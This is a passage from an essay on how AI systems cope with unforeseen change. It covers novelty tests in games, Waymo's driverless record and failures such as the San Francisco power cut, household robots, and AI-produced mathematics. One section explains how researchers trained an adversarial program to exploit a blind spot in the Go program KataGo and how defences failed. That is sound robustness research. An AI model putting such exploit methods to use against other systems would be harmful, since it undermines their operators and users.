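| All games after it | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Last tenth of the games after it | 30% | 72% | 60% |

SAIL-ON's main reaction score divides an agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it. This gives 60/80, or 0.75, for both the adaptive and the robust agent. (Pinto and colleagues use the same name for a different formula, 60/(80 + 60), which gives 0.43.) Another score, the agent's share of the agent's and baseline's combined performance after the change, is 60/(60 + 30), or 0.67, again for both.

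Yet only the adaptive agent learned anything. The change did less harm to the robust agent, and SAIL-ON's testers did find agents like the robust one. Telling the two apart requires looking at the first and last games separately. In the first tenth, the reaction score is 0.38 for the adaptive agent and 0.75 for the robust one.

The testers reset every agent between trials, so the scores can't show whether an agent gets better at dealing with change in general. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that a fully developed system should improve in this way. They call such a system antifragile and give the immune system as an example.

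### Altered Monopoly

Monopoly is easy to modify and remains playable. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) describes a hypothetical game in which half the properties suddenly cost five to ten times as much. An agent that had learned to buy at the old prices would soon go bankrupt. One change in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) leaves the board with two colour groups instead of eight, so only two monopolies are possible.

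*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni et al., 2021) describes the agent that did best on most measures in one of SAIL-ON's Monopoly evaluations. The agent looks one move ahead and estimates the value of the resulting position from factors such as expected rents and the chance of completing a colour group. It keeps the rents, the layout and the dice probabilities as variables and updates them as it plays. If a die gains a side, for example, the agent sees the new number come up and recalculates how often players will land on each property.

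Each trial had 100 games against three fixed opponents, with one hidden change. The agent won 76% of games before the change. The table gives its win rates afterwards.

| Kind of change | Easy | Medium | Hard | Correctly detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 71% | 65% | 29% | 40–48% |
| New values, such as rents | 70% | 94% | 62% | 75–90% |
| New arrangements, such as the order of properties | 75% | 78% | 82% | 32–52% |

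Some changes evidently made the game easier for this agent, since it won more often after them than before. The agent also did not need to notice a change to cope with it. It correctly detected only 32% of the hard rearrangements but won 82% of the games that followed them. It reads some of the game's attributes directly from the simulator, so it may have played correctly on a rearranged board without detecting the change. Holder and colleagues likewise report, across the whole programme, that performance after a change does not directly depend on detecting it accurately.

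The agent's designers did not know which changes would occur, but they had foreseen that rents, dice and layouts might vary and had written a way to update each of them. These changes were therefore known unknowns. A new class of object may not correspond to any variable the agent has. After the hard changes of this kind, the agent's win rate fell to 29%, close to the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. The best rival agent still won 43% of games, so the outcome still depended on skill.

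### Angry Birds and Minecraft

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) combined one change from each of the eight types with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, to make 40 tests. They designed the levels so that the old solution would stop working. Eleven programs and 47 people took part.

One of the programs, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, was tested in three forms. The first kept its weights fixed, the second continued training after the change, and the third used an additional method designed for adapting to changes. The table shows the share of levels solved towards the end of each trial for five of the eight types.

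| Type of change | Fixed network | Continued training | Added method | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 65% | 66% | 79% | 95% |
| Agents | 6% | 21% | 73% | 85% |
| Actions | 7% | 13% | 56% | 78% |
| Interactions | 10% | 24% | 75% | 69% |
| Relations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

This is good evidence of adaptation because the fixed network works as a control. If the change had been harmless, or if training had already covered it, the fixed network would have done well too. It did fairly well on changes to objects, so most of the final score there comes from robustness. For changes to agents, actions and interactions, nearly all of the final score comes from adapting.

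People adapted better than the table suggests. They had only four altered levels per trial, while the programs had 40. The testers told the learning programs when the change happened, but people had to notice it themselves, usually doing so on the first altered level. The network beat people only on the interactions change, which required very accurate shots that may be easier to find in 40 attempts than in four. The relations change was the easiest of the five for people, but none of the eleven programs could cope with it. The difficulty of a change therefore depends on who or what has to adapt to it, and Holder and colleagues say there is no clear way to measure it in advance.

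In PolyCraft, a world based on Minecraft, an agent gathers materials and makes a pogo stick. Holder and colleagues describe two SAIL-ON agents for this world that start from a plan. One predicts the result of each step and, when a prediction is wrong, searches for what has changed. If an axe stops cutting down trees, for example, the agent gets no wood where it predicted some, so it can look for the fault in its knowledge of axes and trees and leave the rest unchanged.

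### Good scores without adaptation

In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) deliberately studied strategies that can't adapt. They took 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and played them against one another under 20 altered sets of payoffs. They also tested ten poker strategies under five altered rules. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, because both players can gain by cooperating, but they scored strategies by the share of contests won.

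Multiplying every payoff by 100 left all the results the same, but other changes reversed the ranking of the strategies. Under one set of payoffs, a player who cooperated with a defector got 15,200 points and the defector got 1,110, so strategies that often cooperated did much better than before. They would have cooperated anyway, so their higher scores did not come from learning that cooperation now earned more points. Average scores for always cooperating and for always defecting ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65 across the changes. Scores for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, varied much less.

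In poker, the player that chose its actions at random had the highest average score under the new rules. Such a player ignores the value of its cards, so it does not play worse when those values change. Stable performance after a change is therefore evidence of adaptation only if the change would have harmed a player that kept its old strategy.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, express this condition mathematically. Their theory starts with a measure of how much two situations differ for the purposes of a task. A situation w is new in the world if it differs by more than a threshold δ from everything the agent has experienced:

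smallest difference between w and any past situation > δ

They define novelty in the agent's observations in the same way, using only what its sensors can register. The third kind, agent novelty, occurs when the agent classifies the situation as new. One kind can occur without another. If a car's brake line starts to leak and no sensor registers it, the situation is new in the world but not in the car's observations. A dirty lens can make a familiar road look new. A car that classifies its first kangaroo as a deer has received a new observation without recognising it as new.

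The theory also measures regret, which is an agent's extra loss compared with the best possible action. Boult and colleagues tested a CartPole agent that simulates the effect of pushing left or right and picks the better option. They changed gravity and the length of the pole, but the agent kept using the old values in its simulations. Over a wide range of these changes it did as well as before, because its simulations, though wrong, still led it to push the right way. A steady sideways force did worsen its performance, because it changed which way the agent needed to push. A change that causes no regret for the best non-adaptive agent can't test adaptation, so testers could run such an agent first and discard every change that doesn't affect its performance.

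The definition is system-centric because it compares a situation only with the agent's own experience. Even if the car's developers had programmed it to respond to kangaroos, the first kangaroo it encountered would still count as new.

### What an adapting agent has to do

Boult and colleagues define when a situation is new, while Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes what an agent should do about it. The agent starts with adequate knowledge of its environment. A sudden, unannounced change then worsens its performance. From limited experience, the agent has to work out when the change occurred and how to revise its knowledge so that it performs acceptably again.

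Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters a new region, where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers. He divides the work into four parts:

1. Performance: the vehicle uses what it knows to pursue its mission.
2. Monitoring: it compares what happens with what it expected, and finds that it is veering to the right.
3. Diagnosis: it considers possible causes, such as a cross-current or a damaged propeller, and chooses between them.
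4. Repair: it corrects only the faulty part of its knowledge, for example by adopting a new model of the propeller.

He also classifies changes by what they alter: space and time, the things in the world, the processes that act on them, or the constraints they obey. This leads to testable predictions. For instance, he expects a change that affects everything, such as thicker water, to do more damage than a local one but to allow faster recovery, because every movement the vehicle makes provides evidence about it.

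Most SAIL-ON agents were planners or small neural networks, but language-model agents face the same problem when a command stops working halfway through a job. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) examines this problem in terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. Claude Opus 4.7 failed similarly in ARC-AGI-3, when it carried a mistaken rule from one level to the next.

### Whether a change from a list is unforeseen

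Boult and colleagues argue that any set of worlds and changes that one can generate from definitions is by definition a closed world. By that standard, no planned test contains an unknown unknown, because somebody has foreseen any change that a tester can write down.

SAIL-ON answered this objection by using outside teams. Under the developer-aware standard, it doesn't matter that the tester knew about a change, because the change can still be completely unexpected for the people who built the agent. The objection is much stronger against researchers who test their own agents on their own changes. It also applies to any test once it is published, because later developers can study its changes and practise on them.

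But the secrecy was only partial, because the developers knew the games and the general types of change. Under the protocol of Pinto and colleagues, agents are also told that exactly one change will occur in each trial. An agent that expects a change can watch for it, whereas a household robot gets no such warning. SAIL-ON therefore tested secret changes of mostly foreseen kinds, which are more novel than a new draw from a known distribution but less so than a wholly unforeseen situation. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes results hard for reviewers to verify, though they consider it essential.

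Changes introduced in the middle of a task should still have limits. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022) argues that open-world learning need not be entirely unconstrained. An agent can learn quickly from a few observations only if it makes strong assumptions, which fits the no free lunch theorem. One reasonable assumption is that most of what the agent knew before the change is still true.

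### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

An opponent who is trying to win may find a weakness that no tester thought to look for. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it completely. The attacking program led KataGo to form a ring of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo played elsewhere until it was too late to save the ring.

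The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. Some Go players had dismissed an earlier attack because it exploited a technicality in the scoring rules, but the ring attack won by capturing stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs. Letting KataGo search more moves made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

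The opponent's strategy had changed while the rules of Go stayed the same, so this change belongs to the "agents" type in SAIL-ON's list. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself. Such rings were probably rare in those games, so its training covered the positions this attacker aimed for much less well than those that strong players reach.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training data. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and replacing the usual type of network with a vision transformer. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the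 ring. The defences had mainly helped the programs handle more examples, without reliably teaching them that a ring can be captured like any other group.

The attackers had a large advantage because they could practise against a fixed copy of the program that never learned from its defeats. An equally thorough search might find blind spots in human players too. But years of ordinary matches, in which opponents tried to play good moves, had not revealed the program's blind spot.

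## Self-driving cars and household robots

Unusual situations turn up on public roads and in people's homes without anyone looking for them, whereas KataGo's blind spot stayed hidden until somebody trained an opponent to find it. Chollet's examples of broad generalisation were a car that could drive itself anywhere and a robot that could make coffee in a random kitchen. By late 2026, driverless cars were an everyday service in parts of many US cities. Household robots could do some chores in homes they had never been in, but mostly in tests run by their makers.

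### The driving record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the leading driverless taxi service. It completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That month it also began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

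Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means it does all the driving without a human, but only in particular areas or conditions.

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The reduction was greatest when vehicles met at intersections (15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404) and much smaller when one vehicle ran into the back of another (88 instead of 169).

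Other evidence supports this. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered the first 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmarks. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general, and 90% fewer than among drivers of the newest cars.

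Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and includes almost no snow. The company also has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't measure how well a careful person drives. But the differences are large enough to show, despite these limits, that the cars are much safer than the average driver on the streets they use.

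This result's implications for adaptation are less clear. Waymo argues that its low crash rates show that its cars can handle many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. It also points out that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter events such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Many events that are rare for one driver are therefore familiar across the fleet, and the developers can train and test for them. Dense coverage of such events in training and testing could explain much of the safety record. A car that stops whenever its software can't classify a situation would also have few serious crashes, even though it would not have handled the situation.

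### Preparing for a new city

A launch can take a lot of preparation, as Waymo's did in San Diego. In January 2025 Waymo named the city as one of the first stops on a tour of test cities (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Road Trip Visiting 10+ Cities in 2025*, 2025). On 3 November 2025 it began driving there to prepare for a service. Each such launch starts with mapping the city (Wessling, *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*, 2025). In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon remove the human specialists from behind the wheel, at first only for rides by its employees. The service opened to anyone with the app on 14 October, more than 11 months after the driving began.

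During this period, Waymo compares the cars' performance with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the software where necessary (Waymo, 2025). The company says each new city requires fewer refinements. If so, most of what the software learned in earlier cities carries over. The 11 months reflect more than the time the software takes to adapt, because a taxi company also needs permits, depots and customers.

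A person who has learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in San Diego and drive away. Waymo, by contrast, sends people to find out what is different about a new city before its cars drive there alone. By then the developers have studied the streets and the system has a map of them, so launches in new cities are weak evidence of adaptation to the unforeseen. A better test would measure how well the current software drives on its first day in an unmapped city, with a specialist at the wheel for safety.

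### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's developers had foreseen dark lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat an intersection with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers blocked the streets.

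Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during a power outage in San Francisco, according to company data reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of the cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

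The software had a suitable rule for a single dark intersection, and asking for confirmation had worked in smaller power cuts. The new problem was that hundreds of cars needed help at once. No car could detect this with its own sensors, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the fleet changed its behaviour by itself. Waymo suspended the service and told the cars to pull over. It then changed the software so that staff can notify the whole fleet of a power cut, after which the cars can cross dark intersections without asking for confirmation. Because people at Waymo adapted to this power cut, the next large one will be a known unknown.

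### School buses and flooded roads

A stopped school bus is one of the most predictable hazards on an American road. In Texas, as in other states, drivers have to stop and wait when the bus flashes its red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, traces the fault to a conflict between two sensible rules. The car was required to wait for the bus, but also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include buses. The rules had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. After that, the system sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and should move. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars by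 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

Incidents continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

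Flooding led to a different kind of failure. On 20 April 2026 an empty car in San Antonio slowed for a flooded stretch of road, then drove into it. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the cars might slow but not stop after detecting water that could be too deep. Lehman and colleagues' point that detecting something new doesn't settle how to respond applies here, although floods are not new. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). Such limits make the cars safer by reducing the range of situations they have to handle.

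The surprises in these cases came from how rules interacted, how many cars needed help, or a response that was too weak, rather than from hazards that were themselves unknown unknowns. In each case people worked out the general lesson and put it into the software, maps or operating limits.

### Remote assistance

Chollet's definition of broad generalisation excludes further human help, so it matters how much help the cars get. In remote assistance, a person in an office sees what the car's sensors show and answers a question or suggests what to do. The car's software still steers and brakes. Waymo says the software can reject a suggestion, but in the school-bus case in January it accepted a wrong one.

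Waymo has about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one helper for about 43 cars, so even if every helper were busy with a different car, only about 2% of the fleet would be getting help at any moment. The helpers therefore can't be doing most of the driving, which some critics suspect they are.

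But unforeseen situations are also a very small part of driving. If a car drives normally 98% of the time and asks for help the rest of the time, the remote worker may be doing nearly all of the adapting. The number of workers can't show whether this is so. Better evidence would be a record of how often the cars ask for help, what they ask about, and what they would have done without an answer. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote workers intervene, and all seven refused to say.

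Asking for help does require some ability, because the car must first detect that its usual rules may not apply. The Go programs failed to detect this when an attacker began to surround their stones. Asking may also be the best policy for a taxi company, since a short delay does much less harm than a crash. However, it is a different ability from working out what to do. The power cut showed the difference, because the cars could still detect a problem when nobody was free to solve it.

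### What safe miles can show

A long record without accidents limits how high the accident rate can be. Suppose the chance of an accident is r in each mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of no accident in n miles is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If r were higher than 3/n, the chance of a record with no accidents would be below 5%, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

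Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its five areas. The table applies the rule to each, with rates given per million miles.

| Area | Miles driven | Upper bound (3/n) | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there. Atlanta's record is equally spotless but too short to show this by itself, since the true rate could be higher than the human one. Austin is borderline. Waymo uses two-sided intervals, which replace the 3 with about 3.7 and raise the Austin bound to about 0.175. Putting a useful bound on the rate of rarer events takes far more miles. To show that fatal crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles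 without one.

The bound applies only if future miles are like past ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the Austin miles involved dark traffic lights (an invented figure). The cars would then have driven about 21,000 such miles without a serious crash, and the bound for those miles alone would be 3/21,000, or about 140 per million. If a long power cut made dark lights a tenth of all driving, the bound on the overall rate would rise from 0.14 to about 14 per million miles. The true rate might still be very low, but the record would no longer be enough to establish that. For a condition that never occurred in those 21 million miles, such as deep snow, the record provides no bound. Good's method for estimating how often new kinds of event will occur also assumes that future miles are like past ones.

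The car's software can change too. Waymo's cars stopped properly for school buses over many millions of miles, but their software then predicted other road users' intentions differently from the August 2025 release, so those miles put no limit on how often that release would fail. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them up would leave too few for reliable statistics. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but the more often a company updates its software, the fewer miles it has with the current version.

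The miles are also not fully independent. Thousands of cars run the same software, so one fault can affect them all in the same week, whereas human drivers tend to make different mistakes. Stanford CIS noted from images of the scene that some of the cars were blocking one another during the power cut. In such conditions, 800 cars provide much less evidence than 800 separate trials would.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

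A car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to pick them up. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence published tests of π0.5, a model that receives camera images and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" and controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The company had collected about 400 hours of training data from robots of this kind in about 100 homes. Most of the training data, including 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training, came from other sources, such as other types of robot and pictures and text from the web.

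The company then tested robots in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, put things away in drawers and collect laundry, and some of the longer jobs took 10 to 15 minutes. Physical Intelligence reported that the robots succeeded consistently at a variety of tasks in each home. However, it scored them by the share of steps they completed. A robot that moves half the dishes into the sink gets about 50%, so a good average score doesn't mean that the robots usually finished the job.

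The most informative experiment varied the number of training homes. The researchers trained versions of the model on robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and gave each version the same number of examples so that only the variety differed. Performance in new homes generally rose as they added locations. With 104, the model did these chores about as well as a control version that had also trained on data from the test homes.

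This is real generalisation, and it meets the system-centric standard, because the homes were new to the robot and it could not have stored the position of every drawer. But a new home of this kind is a known unknown. The developers knew it would have a sink, dishes and drawers, and that their shape and position would vary, so they collected data from about 100 homes to cover that variation. If that was enough to match the performance of a robot trained on the test homes themselves, then the test homes probably differed from one another in ways already represented in the training homes.

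The failures fit this explanation. The company reported persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open. The robot could also get distracted and open and close the same drawer several times. A person faced with an unfamiliar handle usually tries pushing, pulling and sliding it. The home tests were not designed to test whether the robot could learn this way during a task, and they were even further from covering something like a parrot in the kitchen.

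In April 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a successor, π0.7, and emphasised its ability to combine skills in new ways. In one demonstration, a robot used an air fryer to cook a sweet potato. The researchers had found only two episodes involving an air fryer in its training data, and neither showed the whole task. This task is further from the training data than another kitchen sink would be, so it is better evidence of broad generalisation. However, the robot did well only when a person talked it through the steps, which means the person supplied part of the solution, as a remote worker does when helping a self-driving car.

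### The coffee test

To pass Wozniak's test, a robot would have to find the coffee machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use the machine. Robots can already do parts of this. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a robot that made espresso drinks for a whole working day on a professional machine. It had learned from demonstrations, human corrections and its own practice at that task. Its reliability was impressive, but it did not have to find anything in an unfamiliar kitchen or work out how to use a new machine.

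There seems to be no public record of a robot passing the full test by late 2026. A convincing attempt would use many homes that the developers had not chosen, with no earlier visits and no remote help. Ruling out remote help matters because some companies plan to rely on it. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it said that remote operators could guide the robot through chores it hadn't yet learned.

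Passing would also mean less now than when Wozniak proposed the test. Developers have known about it for years, and could collect data on making coffee in hundreds of kitchens with every common type of machine. A robot trained on that data might pass in a random home for the same reason that π0.5 could clear dishes in one. To find out whether it could also cope with something unforeseen, testers could include a few machines that work differently from any in its training data, or ask it without warning to make something other than coffee.

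## Mathematics, research and paid work

Companies can prepare language models for whole fields of work, much as a developer could prepare a robot for the coffee test, so success in many fields is not by itself evidence of adaptation. Judging whether a model adapted also requires knowing what those fields have in common and how new the individual tasks were.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate work in any field that, like the grid puzzles, is covered thoroughly in training and has answers that can be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions, because public code is plentiful and a computer can run a program against tests. From the evidence up to March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation expected models to move into new fields as companies paid for the data and the checks. It thought machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation"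 were still far off.

### A year of mathematical results

Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. Most of its literature is public, and a program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in the Lean language.

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models could solve problems at about contest level. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) calls this judgement obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane. In August the company published ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the main question in each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September the company's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October OpenAI released 722 papers on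 372 open problems.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library declared full confidence in it.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the wave by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Companies choose which successes to announce, but they did not choose this list, so selective reporting can't explain the count.

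The count also doesn't fit the explanation, reasonable a few months earlier, that AI was good at exploring a long tail of problems and solving the easiest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying this. At the time, about 50 Erdős problems had been solved with AI assistance and some 600 remained. Frequent mention measures a problem's fame rather than its difficulty, but many people have usually tried and failed to solve a famous problem.

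Exhaustive search is also a poor explanation. A program might disprove a general claim by trying one object after another until it finds a counterexample, but a proof has to cover every case, often infinitely many. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share in OpenAI's October release, 78 out of 372.

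A supplied strategy doesn't explain most of the October results either. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* recounts that OpenAI mostly used a single prompt, and that the average solution took about three hours' worth of computing on its public service. The prompt encouraged the model to solve the problem even if it was listed as open, which doesn't tell it how to do so. However, OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and it produced some of the biggest results in other ways.

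### Memorised answers and familiar methods

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but some problems listed as open already have a solution in the literature. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some had been solved years earlier. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes most of AI's early help with these problems as a kind of literature search. A forgotten solution is plausible for an obscure problem but not for one as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

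Unpublished work is harder to rule out as a source. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic suggested that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this.

Even a truly open problem may be solvable with familiar methods. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many solutions rearrange existing ideas, and that a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had overlooked. Suppose a proof needs three well-known tools out of 10,000. There are 10,000³, or a trillion, ways to choose them in order, so about 40 bits are enough to specify the right choice. If a model knows all the tools and how to fit them together, then in Chollet's terms it lacks very little of the solution. But people may have missed the combination for decades because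 nobody knew all three tools well.

According to GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy*, many of the October papers connected distant branches of mathematics, using more knowledge than any one person has. One of them proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and its stated contribution was to make two existing methods compatible. Yet Leech and colleagues quote a number theorist who said nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis.

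Other experts give the models more credit for originality. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* of "clever new ideas" in the October papers. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua says that no human would have thought of the tools Claude used to prove Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation. Shashua runs an AI start-up, so he has a stake in the subject. The tools may also have been known already, even if the choice of them was unexpected.

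How mathematicians later use a proof is better evidence. A week after the May result, human researchers adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. If the technique had been a routine application of what they already knew, they would probably have used it before.

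An open problem meets the developer-aware standard in one important respect, because the developers don't have the answer either. But they are familiar with the kind of task. They know that they will ask for proofs, and can train a model on millions of problems with automatic checking. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a known unknown, even though people and machines took 167 years to find it.

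### A fixed list of open problems

Tao complained in 2026 that most evidence about AI in mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. He said companies announced successes but not failures, and often left the cost and the amount of human help unclear. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid these problems by choosing in advance 68 conjectures associated with Erdős that were open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had to write a proof or disproof that Lean accepted. It had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

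A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it resolved five in all.

| Subject of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets in which every selection has a different total | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
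| Graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| Graphs that avoid a smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Erdős posed the problem about totals in 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different total. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that no fixed fraction works, however small.

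GPT-6 Astra found three distinct arguments for two of the conjectures. A model recalling a hidden solution would probably give the same argument each time, so this is some evidence against recall, though Adamczewski and Bloom counted the arguments after only a first look.

The 3% may understate the model's ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks a standard result the argument needs. Bloom also chose the problems by what he calls a personal judgement of their difficulty and interest.

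OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model behind its October release, so the 372 it published are about 9%. By OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the published problems, or about 6% of the total, and solved special cases of another 27%. The company has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Such data would help to show whether the model adapted to unfamiliar problems or relied on what its training covered. If it failed mostly in branches of mathematics with little published work, its success would seem to depend on how well its training covered each branch.

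### Research without a known question or a quick check

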